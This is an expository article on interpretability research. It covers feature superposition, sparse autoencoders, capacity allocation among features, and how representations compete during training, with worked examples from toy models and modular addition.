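# Competition between features during training and the stability of interpretations

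## Features, dictionaries and checkpoints

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. They often produce a labelled direction, which is a pattern of internal activity that they have shown appears in a certain situation, such as when the input is in French or when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. The label holds for one set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers then train the model further, adapt it to a new task, or use it to teach a smaller model. After any of these steps the label may be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the label alone.

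Companies already rely on labels of this kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small detectors that read the internal activity of Gemini, Google's language model, and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has put such detectors into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes an "implicit contract" behind detectors like these. Developers train the detector once, on the original model, and keep using it unchanged after they fine-tune or compress the model. This works only if the model keeps representing the property being detected in the same way.

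A label can also fail when the model hasn't changed. Researchers find many of their directions by training a second network on the model's activity, and training that second network again may produce different directions. Assessing whether an interpretation is stable therefore requires separating changes in the model from changes in the second network.

### Features and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. The length of this list, often several thousand, is the number of dimensions of the layer. Each position in the list is a neuron.

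A feature is a property of the input that the network represents: the text is in French, the sentence mentions a dog. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If the features have directions w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, and are present with strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, the activation x is the weighted sum

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

The best-known illustration of features as directions comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for single words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". But giving each feature one direction is a simplification. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, discuss the days of the week, which some networks appear to arrange in a circle that no single direction can capture. Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Elhage, Hume and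 colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and leaned towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to.

A space with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

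The smallest useful example has three features, "French", "dog" and "question", in two dimensions. Their directions are vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. If only "French" is active, with strength 1, its reading is correctly 1, but the readings for "dog" and "question" are both −½, even though neither is active. These false readings are called interference. They do no harm here because a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged, removes them. Each feature can therefore be read back exactly when it is active alone.

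Features interfere when they are active together. If "French" and "dog" are both active with strength 1, each is read as ½. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and no method of reading the activation can distinguish that input from one with no active features. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. Rare features can therefore share space with little interference, and large layers have room for many of them, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

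The picture also shows why a single neuron is a poor guide to features. If "French" points along the first axis of the sheet, the first neuron takes the value 1 for "French" and −½ for each of the other two features, so it responds to all three. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Superposition is one explanation for such neurons, but not the only one. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles in two dimensions, each aligned with one neuron. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and the network loses no information. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition, which depends on the angles between feature directions.

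### Probes and sparse autoencoders

If neurons do not correspond to features, researchers have to find the features' directions by other means, the simplest of which is a probe. The researcher chooses a property in advance, collects inputs with and without it, records the network's activations, and trains a small classifier to distinguish the two groups. A linear probe learns one direction and one constant. Its score for an activation is the projection onto that direction plus the constant, and the probe flags the activation when the score passes a chosen threshold. Probes require little extra computation because the monitored model computes the activations anyway, as Kramár and colleagues point out.

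A good score shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it. A feature's read-out is how later parts of the network use it. To learn about the read-out, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the direction and measuring how the output changes.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties. It is a small network that takes an activation x, turns it into a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the two halves are

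z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)  (the encoder)

x̂ = Dz + b  (the decoder)

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent owns one column of D, its decoder vector, which is the direction that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation when it is active. Because the decoder vectors work like entries in a lexicon, from which the SAE composes every activation, researchers also call the whole thing a dictionary.

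Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true and the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths of all active latents multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ yields fewer active latents and a rougher reconstruction. Because the penalty depends on how strong the active latents are as well as how many there are, it has the side effect of pulling their values towards zero.

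Gao and colleagues avoid this with a rule called TopK. For each activation, the encoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. This fixes sparsity from the start, so the loss doesn't need the penalty and is just the reconstruction error.

Researchers choose how many latents a dictionary has. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4, but that number doesn't measure how many features GPT-4 represents. After training, a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which a latent is active and proposes a description. These descriptions can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an earlier automatic labelling method gave the description "stop" a high score.

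A latent is a candidate feature, which may or may not match a feature of the network. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish the two terms, but much of the literature does not. For example, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses "feature" for a single column of the decoder, so "feature stability" in its title means the stability of latents.

### Seeds, checkpoints and stages of training

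Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices. For a language model, these are the initial weights and the order in which the training text arrives (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025, *PolyPythias*). A dictionary has its own seed, independent of the seed of the network it is used to interpret.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. The runs that van der Wal and colleagues released have 143,000 steps and 154 checkpoints each. One checkpoint was saved before the first step, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest at every thousandth step. The early checkpoints are closer together so that researchers can study the start of training in detail.

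Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of that model on a smaller, selected set of data. Current models go through several stages of both kinds. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then briefly trained them to handle long documents. Three more stages followed, together called post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The institute published the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final models, which most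 developers do not do. Developers can also produce a new model by distillation, in which they train a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network.

### Competition in the network and in the dictionary

"Competition" here is a metaphor for many items sharing one loss and one limited resource, so that a gain for one can harm another. This happens in two places.

In the network, features compete for dimensions. Elhage and colleagues describe the training of their small models as a balance of two forces. Representing another feature lowers the loss by an amount that depends on the feature's importance, meaning its weight in the loss. Overlap with other features raises the loss through interference. They find that the network either does not learn a feature, learns it in superposition with others, or gives it a dimension of its own. A feature's capacity, the fraction of one dimension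 that it has to itself, measures this outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

Latents in a dictionary compete to account for activations that the network has already produced, while the network's weights stay fixed. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, explain this competition with the example of wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. A wet roof is evidence of rain, and because rain would also explain the wet grass, the sprinkler becomes less likely, even without new evidence about the sprinkler itself. Statisticians call this explaining away. Similarly, when latents have overlapping decoder vectors, how active one should be depends on how much of the activation the others already cover. Overlap is unavoidable in any dictionary with more latents than the layer has dimensions. Under TopK, the competition is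 explicit because a latent that enters the top k pushes another one out.

The three features on the flat sheet show what this can do to an interpretation. Take a dictionary with three latents, one along each feature. To rebuild an input with "French" and "dog" both at strength 1, it needs two latents at strength 1, which costs a penalty of 2λ. Now add a fourth latent whose decoder vector points halfway between "French" and "dog". The sum of those two directions happens to have length 1, so the new latent rebuilds the same activation alone, at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. The loss favours the second solution. A researcher who inspects the larger dictionary will find a latent for French text about dogs, and a "French" latent that is silent on exactly those texts. The network still represents the same three features in the same three directions. (A general latent that goes silent in this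 way is a case of absorption; in splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one.)

Two dictionaries can therefore differ even when the network has not changed. If a researcher trains one dictionary on an early checkpoint and a new one on a late checkpoint, some of the latents that appear only in the second may reflect what the network learned in between, and others may be products of the second dictionary's own training. Training another dictionary on the early checkpoint with a different seed would show roughly how many differences arise without any change in the network. Another option is a crosscoder, a single SAE trained on several checkpoints at once.

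### Three questions of stability

Suppose a researcher finds a latent and labels it "French". This finding could be stable in three senses, and knowing whether it is stable in one is not enough to know whether it is stable in the others.

To test whether a latent would come back in another dictionary, the researcher keeps the network and its activations fixed and retrains the dictionary from another seed, so any difference is due to how the dictionary was trained. The chance that a latent reappears is its seed stability. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that a latent that reappears is more than an accident of a single training run. Such a latent can still be misleading. Two dictionaries with four latents each, trained on the flat-sheet example, could both learn "French text about dogs", because the same loss favours it in both.

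A feature's label may not hold at a later checkpoint of the same pretraining run, because the network changes, though its task and sources of text normally stay the same. *LensLapse* (2026), which presents a tool for browsing checkpoints, notes that researchers apply interpretability methods almost exclusively to finished models, although the phenomena they study emerge during training. The label can fail because the feature's direction turns. After a turn of 60 degrees, a projection onto the old direction picks up only half of the feature's strength, and after 90 degrees it picks up nothing. The label can also fail because the inputs that activate the feature change while its direction stays the same.

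An interpretation may not hold in a successor made by fine-tuning or distillation, because the training data change and usually the objective does too. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions, and for three of them follows the change stage by stage through released checkpoints. Fine-tuning can leave a feature's direction in place but change how later layers use it. A probe for French would then still detect French correctly, but a researcher who used it to predict what the model does with French text would be wrong. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and normally keeps the same layers and dimensions, so a researcher can at least try the old direction on the new activations. Distillation poses a more basic problem, because the student network may have fewer dimensions and its own random start. The researcher must then work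 out how the two spaces correspond before applying the old direction.

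## Capacity as a limited resource

Competition inside the network is the easier of the two kinds to quantify. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treat the dimensions of a layer as a fixed resource and ask which division of it among features gives the lowest loss. In that division, the capacity a feature receives depends on how much the other features matter.

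### A feature's share of a dimension

The vector wᵢ that represents feature i need not have length 1. A longer vector means that the network writes the feature more strongly, and a vector of length zero means that it ignores the feature. The capacity of feature i is

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The dot product wᵢ·wⱼ is the amount that feature j contributes to a reading taken along wᵢ. If the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, Cᵢ is the fraction of the variance in that reading that comes from feature i. The rest is interference. A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1, and an ignored feature has capacity 0 by convention.

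In the example of "French", "dog" and "question" at 120 degrees, each vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the other two. Each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, so the three features share two dimensions equally. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have a capacity of ½ each, and five features arranged as a pentagon have ⅖ each.

In all three arrangements the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, D, and no arrangement can exceed it. Each feature's dot products with all N features form a vector in N dimensions, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between the i-th of these vectors and the i-th coordinate axis. Because the feature vectors have only D dimensions, the vectors of dot products all lie in one D-dimensional subspace. The vector in that subspace closest in angle to the i-th axis is the projection of the axis's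 unit vector, so Cᵢ is at most the squared length of that projection. Over all N axes, these squared lengths add up to D.

The total capacity can be less than D. For example, two feature vectors of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart in a plane have a capacity of 0.8 each, which wastes 0.4 of a dimension. Capacities also don't determine the vectors' directions, since rotating all the vectors together leaves every Cᵢ unchanged.

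### The allocation rule

If giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss L, the best network uses all D dimensions, and the remaining problem is how to divide them among the features. The marginal value of capacity for feature i is −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the amount by which the loss falls per unit increase in the feature's capacity Cᵢ.

At the optimum, all partly represented features (those with capacity between 0 and 1) have the same marginal value. Moving a tiny amount of capacity from one of these features to another changes the loss by that amount times the difference between their marginal values. If the values differed, a move in one direction would lower the loss, so the division would not be optimal. A feature's marginal value may be higher than the common one if its capacity is 1, because it can't gain any more, and lower if its capacity is 0, because it has none to lose.

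This explains why many features in toy models have a capacity of exactly 0 or exactly 1. The argument also works for other definitions of capacity, as long as each permitted division of capacity is achievable with some set of vectors. Scherlis and colleagues prove that their definition meets this condition.

Two features can have equal marginal values for capacity even when sharing it is not the best allocation. Suppose two identical features each have half of a single dimension. If returns diminish, meaning that each extra unit of capacity is worth less than the last, shifting capacity from one feature to the other raises the loss, because the benefit to one is smaller than the harm to the other. If returns increase, the same shift lowers the loss, and further shifts keep lowering it until one feature has the whole dimension.

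### Why sparse inputs favour sharing

Whether returns diminish depends on the inputs. Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has to compute

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + v₃x₃² + …

where xᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ its importance. The network has D neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. With fewer neurons than features, it cannot match the target in general.

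The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis k, here the average of xᵢ⁴, is 3 for a bell curve and larger for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. If nᵢ is the squared length of wᵢ, the expected squared error is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first part penalises representing a feature with the wrong strength. The second penalises interference, which appears as products of two different features that are in the output but not in the target. High kurtosis increases the weight of the first part but not the second, so the network gains more by representing an extra feature than it loses by letting that feature overlap with others.

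By the definition of capacity, the interference part equals 2 Σᵢ nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1). Choosing the best length for each vector then gives feature i a marginal value of

2 × [(k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]²

For k above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns diminish and it can be optimal for features to share dimensions. For k below 3, returns increase, and the D most important features take one dimension each. Sparsity raises kurtosis. A feature that is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed over a range symmetric about zero when active, has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, so in this model such features can share dimensions only if each is active on fewer than 60% of inputs.

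Features that share must have the same value inside the square brackets. Calling that value λ and solving for the capacity gives

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. The number λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to D, and the common marginal value is 2λ². (This λ is unrelated to the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder.) A feature has a dimension to itself if its importance is at least λ, and the network ignores it if its importance is at most 2λ/(k − 1).

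### A worked example

Take two dimensions, three features and a kurtosis of 9, which for the features just described means that each is active on one input in five. The formula becomes

Cᵢ = 4vᵢ/(3λ) − ⅓

Let the importances be 3, 1 and 1. Suppose feature 1 takes a full dimension. Features 2 and 3 are equally important, so they split the other dimension equally, and ½ = 4/(3λ) − ⅓ gives λ = 1.6. Feature 1's importance is above 1.6, so the assumption that it takes a full dimension was right. The table shows the same calculation for two larger values of feature 3's importance.

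| Importances of features 1, 2, 3 | λ | Capacities of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2.4 | 1, 0.22, 0.78 |
| 3, 1, 3 | 3.11 | 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 |

Feature 2's importance never changes, but it loses about four fifths of its capacity because the marginal value a feature needs to keep its capacity rises from about 5 to about 19.

In the first two rows, feature 1 occupies one dimension alone, so features 2 and 3 have to lie along the same line. Feature 2 can therefore keep exactly the same direction while interference grows from 50% to 78% of the variance in a reading along it. A researcher who had labeled that direction would miss the increase in interference if they compared only the directions.

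In this example, raising the importance of feature 3 reduces feature 2's capacity only up to a point. Once the importance of feature 3 passes 3.2, feature 3 has a full dimension and cannot use more, and feature 2 keeps a capacity of about 0.08. Feature 2 loses all its capacity only if feature 1 also becomes more important, for instance with importances 4, 1 and 4. With a kurtosis below 3, feature 2 would not lose capacity gradually. It might have a full dimension in the first row, where it ties with feature 3, but it would have no capacity in the second.

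Each row of the table is the solution to a separate optimisation problem: the best network for one of three sets of importances. The table doesn't show the path that training would take from one solution to the next. A network trained on the first set and then on the third might settle on a different solution from the one in the table, or might reach that solution by a path on which feature 2 temporarily does worse.

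### Phase diagrams in toy models

This way of thinking began with the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, who called the same quantity "feature dimensionality". Their network compresses a list of n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature vectors, and b holds one constant per feature. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1. The loss sums each feature's squared error, weighted by its importance. With five features in two dimensions, the network represents only the two most important features if all five are always active. If each feature is zero 80% of the time, it represents four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represents all five, as a pentagon.

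The smallest case, two features in one dimension, can be worked out by hand. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, as in an example by Shi and colleagues. Suppose also that feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance I, which is at most 1. A network that always outputs 0 for feature 2 has an expected loss of Ip. If the network instead represents the two features in opposite directions, the ReLU lets it recover both correctly unless both are active. In that case they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, so its expected loss is (1 + I)p².

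Sharing is better if p is below I/(1 + I). For equally important features the border is at one input in two, and for a second feature with a tenth of the importance it is at one input in eleven. If feature 2 is the more important one, the same reasoning applies with the roles reversed, and past the border the network drops feature 1. Plotting importance against sparsity therefore gives three regions, in which the network ignores feature 2, shares the dimension, or gives feature 2 the whole of it. (The exact border depends on details. A network that outputs the average of the dropped feature instead of 0 does better, which moves the border for equally important features to one input in three.)

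Elhage and colleagues drew such a phase diagram by training ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity and discarding the worst. The trained networks showed the same abrupt borders as the calculated losses. A similar diagram for three features in two dimensions also has sharp borders.

The quadratic model and the model of Elhage and colleagues show the same broad pattern but differ in the details. With six features in three dimensions, the quadratic model gives a feature its own dimension once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others, however sparse the inputs are. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the model of Elhage and colleagues on the same problem, features stayed in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest. Many had a capacity close to ½, which corresponds to opposite pairs. Each pair is a separate block, and the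 capacities within a block must add up to a whole number. The quadratic model puts all the features that share dimensions in one block and can divide the block's capacity among them in any proportion. The allocation rule applies to both models, but the marginal values it uses are specific to each network. Elhage and colleagues found it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

### Width and the number of features

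The early toy models were tiny. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) train the same kind of model with 10,000 features, an average of 50 of which are active on each input, and vary the number of dimensions. All features are equally important, and in the first experiments they are also equally frequent.

In narrow networks the features nevertheless split into two groups, one with vectors of roughly equal length and the other with vectors of almost zero length. As the network gets wider, the second group shrinks, and above a critical width it disappears. The paper calls this a transition from partial to full representation. This transition differs from the onset of superposition, because even the narrow networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

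The transition results from two costs. Dropping a feature causes an error that doesn't depend on the width. Representing it causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as the network gets wider. The two costs become comparable at a width proportional to

E × log(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E the average number of active ones. For 10,000 features with 50 active, this comes to about 265, times a constant that the formula leaves open. Below the critical width, extra dimensions reduce the loss slowly. Above it, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

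This result conflicts with the closed form of the quadratic model, in which identical sparse features always receive equal shares of capacity, however many there are. In the networks that Guo and colleagues trained, some identical features got a usable vector and others got nothing. Because the data do not distinguish between these features, importance can't explain which ones got nothing. That leaves chance, the subject of the next section.

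When features differ in frequency, the more frequent ones occupy more dimensions and have less interference, and the network drops the rarest first. Representing every feature then requires a wider network. If real features behave the same way, a network that is too small would first drop the rare properties that a safety monitor looks for.

### Which neurons become selective as models grow

The toy models suggest that a larger network should free more features from sharing. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, look for this in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They study "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in independently trained models. To find them in language models, they run two models on the same roughly 10 million tokens, correlate the activity of every neuron in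 one with every neuron in the other, and keep the pairs in which each neuron is the other's best match.

Larger models have more of these shared neurons, but the number grows more slowly than model size. It scales as a power of the total neuron count, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a model with ten times as many neurons has only three to five times as many shared ones. Untrained networks have few matches and don't show this trend.

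To explain this, Dravid and colleagues use another version of the allocation rule. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature of rank r has an importance proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ, which compares its signal in the neuron that captures it best with the interference there. (Unlike capacity, this score can exceed 1.) The network maximises

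Σᵣ (importance of r) × log(1 + sᵣ)

while the scores add up to at most a fixed multiple of the number of neurons, N. The logarithm produces diminishing returns. Equal marginal values then mean that importance divided by 1 + sᵣ is the same for every partly isolated feature, so isolation declines with rank and reaches zero at a cutoff. The cutoff moves outwards as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features isolated well enough to match across models. The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2.

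That agreement is weak evidence, because the list of importances was assumed, not measured, and any exponent between 0 and 1 can be matched by some value of β. A second, more specific prediction is that as models grow, neurons that already isolate a feature should become more selective, while the rest remain mixed. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the output weights of Rosetta neurons do concentrate on fewer words of the vocabulary in larger models, whereas those of other neurons stay unselective on average. For vision models, GPT-5.4 judged whether the images that most activate a neuron share a visual feature. The proportion of neurons whose images did so rose with scale for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. Both measures are proxies for selectivity, but they move in the predicted direction.

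Selectivity can be useful in practice. One Rosetta neuron from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model picked out JavaScript functions from a mixed collection of code with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09. These comparisons are between separately trained models of different sizes. How a neuron becomes selective during a single training run remains an open question, and the authors say their model does not derive selectivity from training.

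### The loss decides who shares

How a network divides its capacity among features also depends on how the loss weights errors. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network of 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 input features. Each feature was zero 98% of the time, so an input had two active features on average.

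When the network was trained on squared error, it learned 50 of the 100 features perfectly and the other 50 not at all. Training it on the fourth power of the error instead led it to learn all 100 about equally well. The other exponents tested above 2, which ranged from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect, and the results barely differed across ten seeds.

The reason is that the two losses weigh one large error against many small ones differently. An error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of ½ under squared error, and as much as sixteen under the fourth power. The fourth power therefore penalizes ignoring a feature completely more heavily, relative to a little interference everywhere. In the network trained on the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features. To check that these groups of neurons carried a feature's identity, the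 researchers moved the activity caused by one feature onto the neurons of another that used equally many. The network's largest output then switched to the second feature in every case.

Squared error does produce sharing in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but there the network only has to store and recover the features, while here it has to compute something from them. Shi and colleagues conclude that task, architecture and loss need to be studied together, and warn against inferring a general difference between storing and computing from this one comparison. Language models also differ in their loss, because developers normally pretrain them with cross-entropy, which penalises giving a low probability to the correct next token. A feature's importance and sparsity are therefore not enough to predict whether it will share.

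### Problems with the resource picture

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers discuss as capacity, and these are not equivalent, so capacity is not a single, well-defined budget. Cᵢ describes only the geometry of the feature vectors. It doesn't determine how accurately a later layer can recover a feature, or whether the network uses it. For example, two rare features on one line have a capacity of ½ each. A ReLU recovers them almost perfectly, while the best linear read-out explains at most half of the variance of either.

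Other definitions of capacity count different things. Recovering every combination of up to s active features with one fixed linear map requires a layer width that grows roughly with s². Methods that solve an optimisation problem for each input need a width that grows roughly with s. The number of messages that a layer can distinguish depends on its numerical precision as well as its width. A layer that can store a huge number of sparse features may be able to compute far fewer new ones from them. Saying that a network has "run out of capacity" is therefore ambiguous without a definition of capacity.

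Capacity has two common geometric measures. Besides their main definition, Scherlis and colleagues propose one that first rescales the space so that the feature vectors spread evenly in all directions. The two vectors at 60 degrees each have a capacity of 0.8 under the main definition and 1 under the alternative. Capacities under the alternative always add up to the number of dimensions the vectors span, so they cannot show waste. The two measures agree whenever the main one reaches its upper limit. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that toy models reached this limit across 3,200 training runs, so the choice of measure may matter little for them. Nobody has established the same for a language model.

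The models also leave out ways in which features help each other. Scherlis and colleagues assume independent features, for which overlap is always harmful. Real features are often correlated, and overlap between correlated features can help recover them. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines a network that compresses words into 800 dimensions. A linear read-out recovered the 522 most frequent words well enough to pass the paper's threshold despite their overlap, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear one. Groups of words also separated at different widths. In one network, the months were already at right angles to one another while the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. For such groups, less overlap isn't necessarily better, and a low Cᵢ doesn't necessarily mean that a feature has lost out in competition with others.

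The total capacity is also uncertain. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that the number of features a transformer, the standard design for language models, can represent depends on how much overlap between features it tolerates. That tolerance emerges from training, so layer width alone does not determine how many features fit.

The hardest problem is that there is no list of a real network's features or their importances. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) fixes the features in advance for this reason, and *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies Cᵢ to forgetting in a framework where each feature has a known vector. In a trained language model, omitting any feature distorts the result, because the denominator of Cᵢ sums over all features. In the example of "French", "dog" and "question", a researcher who overlooked "question" would calculate a capacity of 0.8 for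 "French" instead of ⅔.

Using the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder as the list doesn't solve this. The larger dictionary in that example had a fourth latent, halfway between "French" and "dog". Including it lowers the calculated capacity of "French" from 0.67 to 0.57, although the network is the same. A researcher who measured capacity with a small dictionary at one checkpoint and a larger one at the next could mistake this drop for a feature losing capacity.

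## How representations compete during training

The allocation rule describes the best division of a network's dimensions among features, but training may end with a different one. When several divisions are equally good, as with the identical features in the narrow networks of Guo and colleagues, something other than the loss determines which one the network learns. This is easiest to study on a task for which researchers can list all the candidate representations in advance.

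### Circles in modular addition

Addition modulo p means adding two whole numbers, dividing by p and keeping the remainder, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. Small networks often solve this task by arranging the numbers in circles, so that adding corresponds to rotating around a circle. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an early study of competition between representations, examines which circles a network keeps.

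For p = 59 there are 29 possible circles. The circle with frequency k places the number t at

(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

With frequency 1, the numbers go around in their usual order. With frequency 2, the neighbours of 0 are 29 and 30.

For each number, the network stored a list of 128 values, called an embedding. It passed the embeddings of the two inputs through two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Since the embeddings started out random, they contained a weak version of every circle. Ding and colleagues used a Fourier transform to measure the strength of each circle, which they called its signal. Over 30,000 training steps, three to five circles kept a strong signal and the others faded to almost zero.

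To test how much the initial embedding determines which circles survive, the researchers took ten random embeddings and trained each one 50 times, varying the other initial weights and the data split. Circles with a stronger initial signal survived in more runs, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial signal and survival rate. The researchers also changed the signal of a single circle before training. The circle survived in nearly every run when they raised its signal far above the rest, and rarely when they lowered it far below. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because only that signal had changed. Initial strength doesn't fully determine the outcome, however. In runs that began with only two noticeable circles, the stronger one always survived, but the network sometimes revived a circle whose signal had started near zero.

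Circles whose signals held up best in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both the initial signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, a classifier that labels every circle "dead" is right 83% to 90% of the time, so the accuracy is informative only if the two groups were about equally large.

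Ding and colleagues compare the width of the embedding to the resources of an ecosystem. More circles survived as they widened it from 16 to 128 dimensions. But a circle needs only two dimensions, so 128 dimensions can hold all 29 circles at right angles to one another, and a shortage of dimensions can't explain why so few survived. Much of the pressure came from weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Without it, all the circles survived, but the network failed on sums it had not seen. As the researchers increased weight decay from zero, gradually fewer circles survived. After about 1,000 steps, the loss hardly changed the embeddings, and weight decay caused most of the remaining change.

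The surviving circles also complement each other. The network can use a circle to score each candidate answer by how close it lies to the correct one, which scores 1. With 59 numbers on the circle, the two nearest wrong answers still score 0.994. Numbers have different neighbours on a circle with another frequency, so adding that circle's scores widens the gap. A trained network could not do the task when the researchers kept only one of its circles. With two circles the loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero.

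Two circles can be enough instead of three. When the researchers started training with only the two circles that had ended up strongest in an earlier run from the same embedding, the network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with just those two. When they started with two circles picked at random, the network ended with at least three.

To describe how the circles affect one another, Ding and colleagues first tried the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. These contain products of two population sizes. For 29 circles there are 435 such products, counting squares, and the equations fitted the measured rates of change almost perfectly. When the researchers used them to compute whole trajectories, however, the errors accumulated and the calculation became unstable, which they put down to overfitting. A linear equation without the products worked better:

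dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of circle i. A negative aᵢⱼ means that circle j inhibits circle i, and a positive one means that it helps. The fits contained coefficients of both signs. The individual coefficients are less certain than the overall fit, because a version that forced most of them to zero reproduced the trajectories about as well. The data therefore don't determine which circles compete with which.

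### How a frequency takes over a neuron

More recent theory explains how a small initial advantage can decide the outcome. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron starts with random weights that mix all frequencies and ends up with a single frequency. In each neuron, every frequency has one size and phase (the position of the wave's peak) in the incoming weights and another in the outgoing weights.

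In a trained neuron, the outgoing phase ψ is twice the incoming phase φ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a frequency is from this arrangement, and it moves steadily towards zero during training. The magnitude of a frequency grows at a rate that depends on cos D, so well-aligned frequencies grow fastest. Growth also speeds up as the magnitude increases. The frequency that ends up dominant usually starts out both large in magnitude and well aligned.

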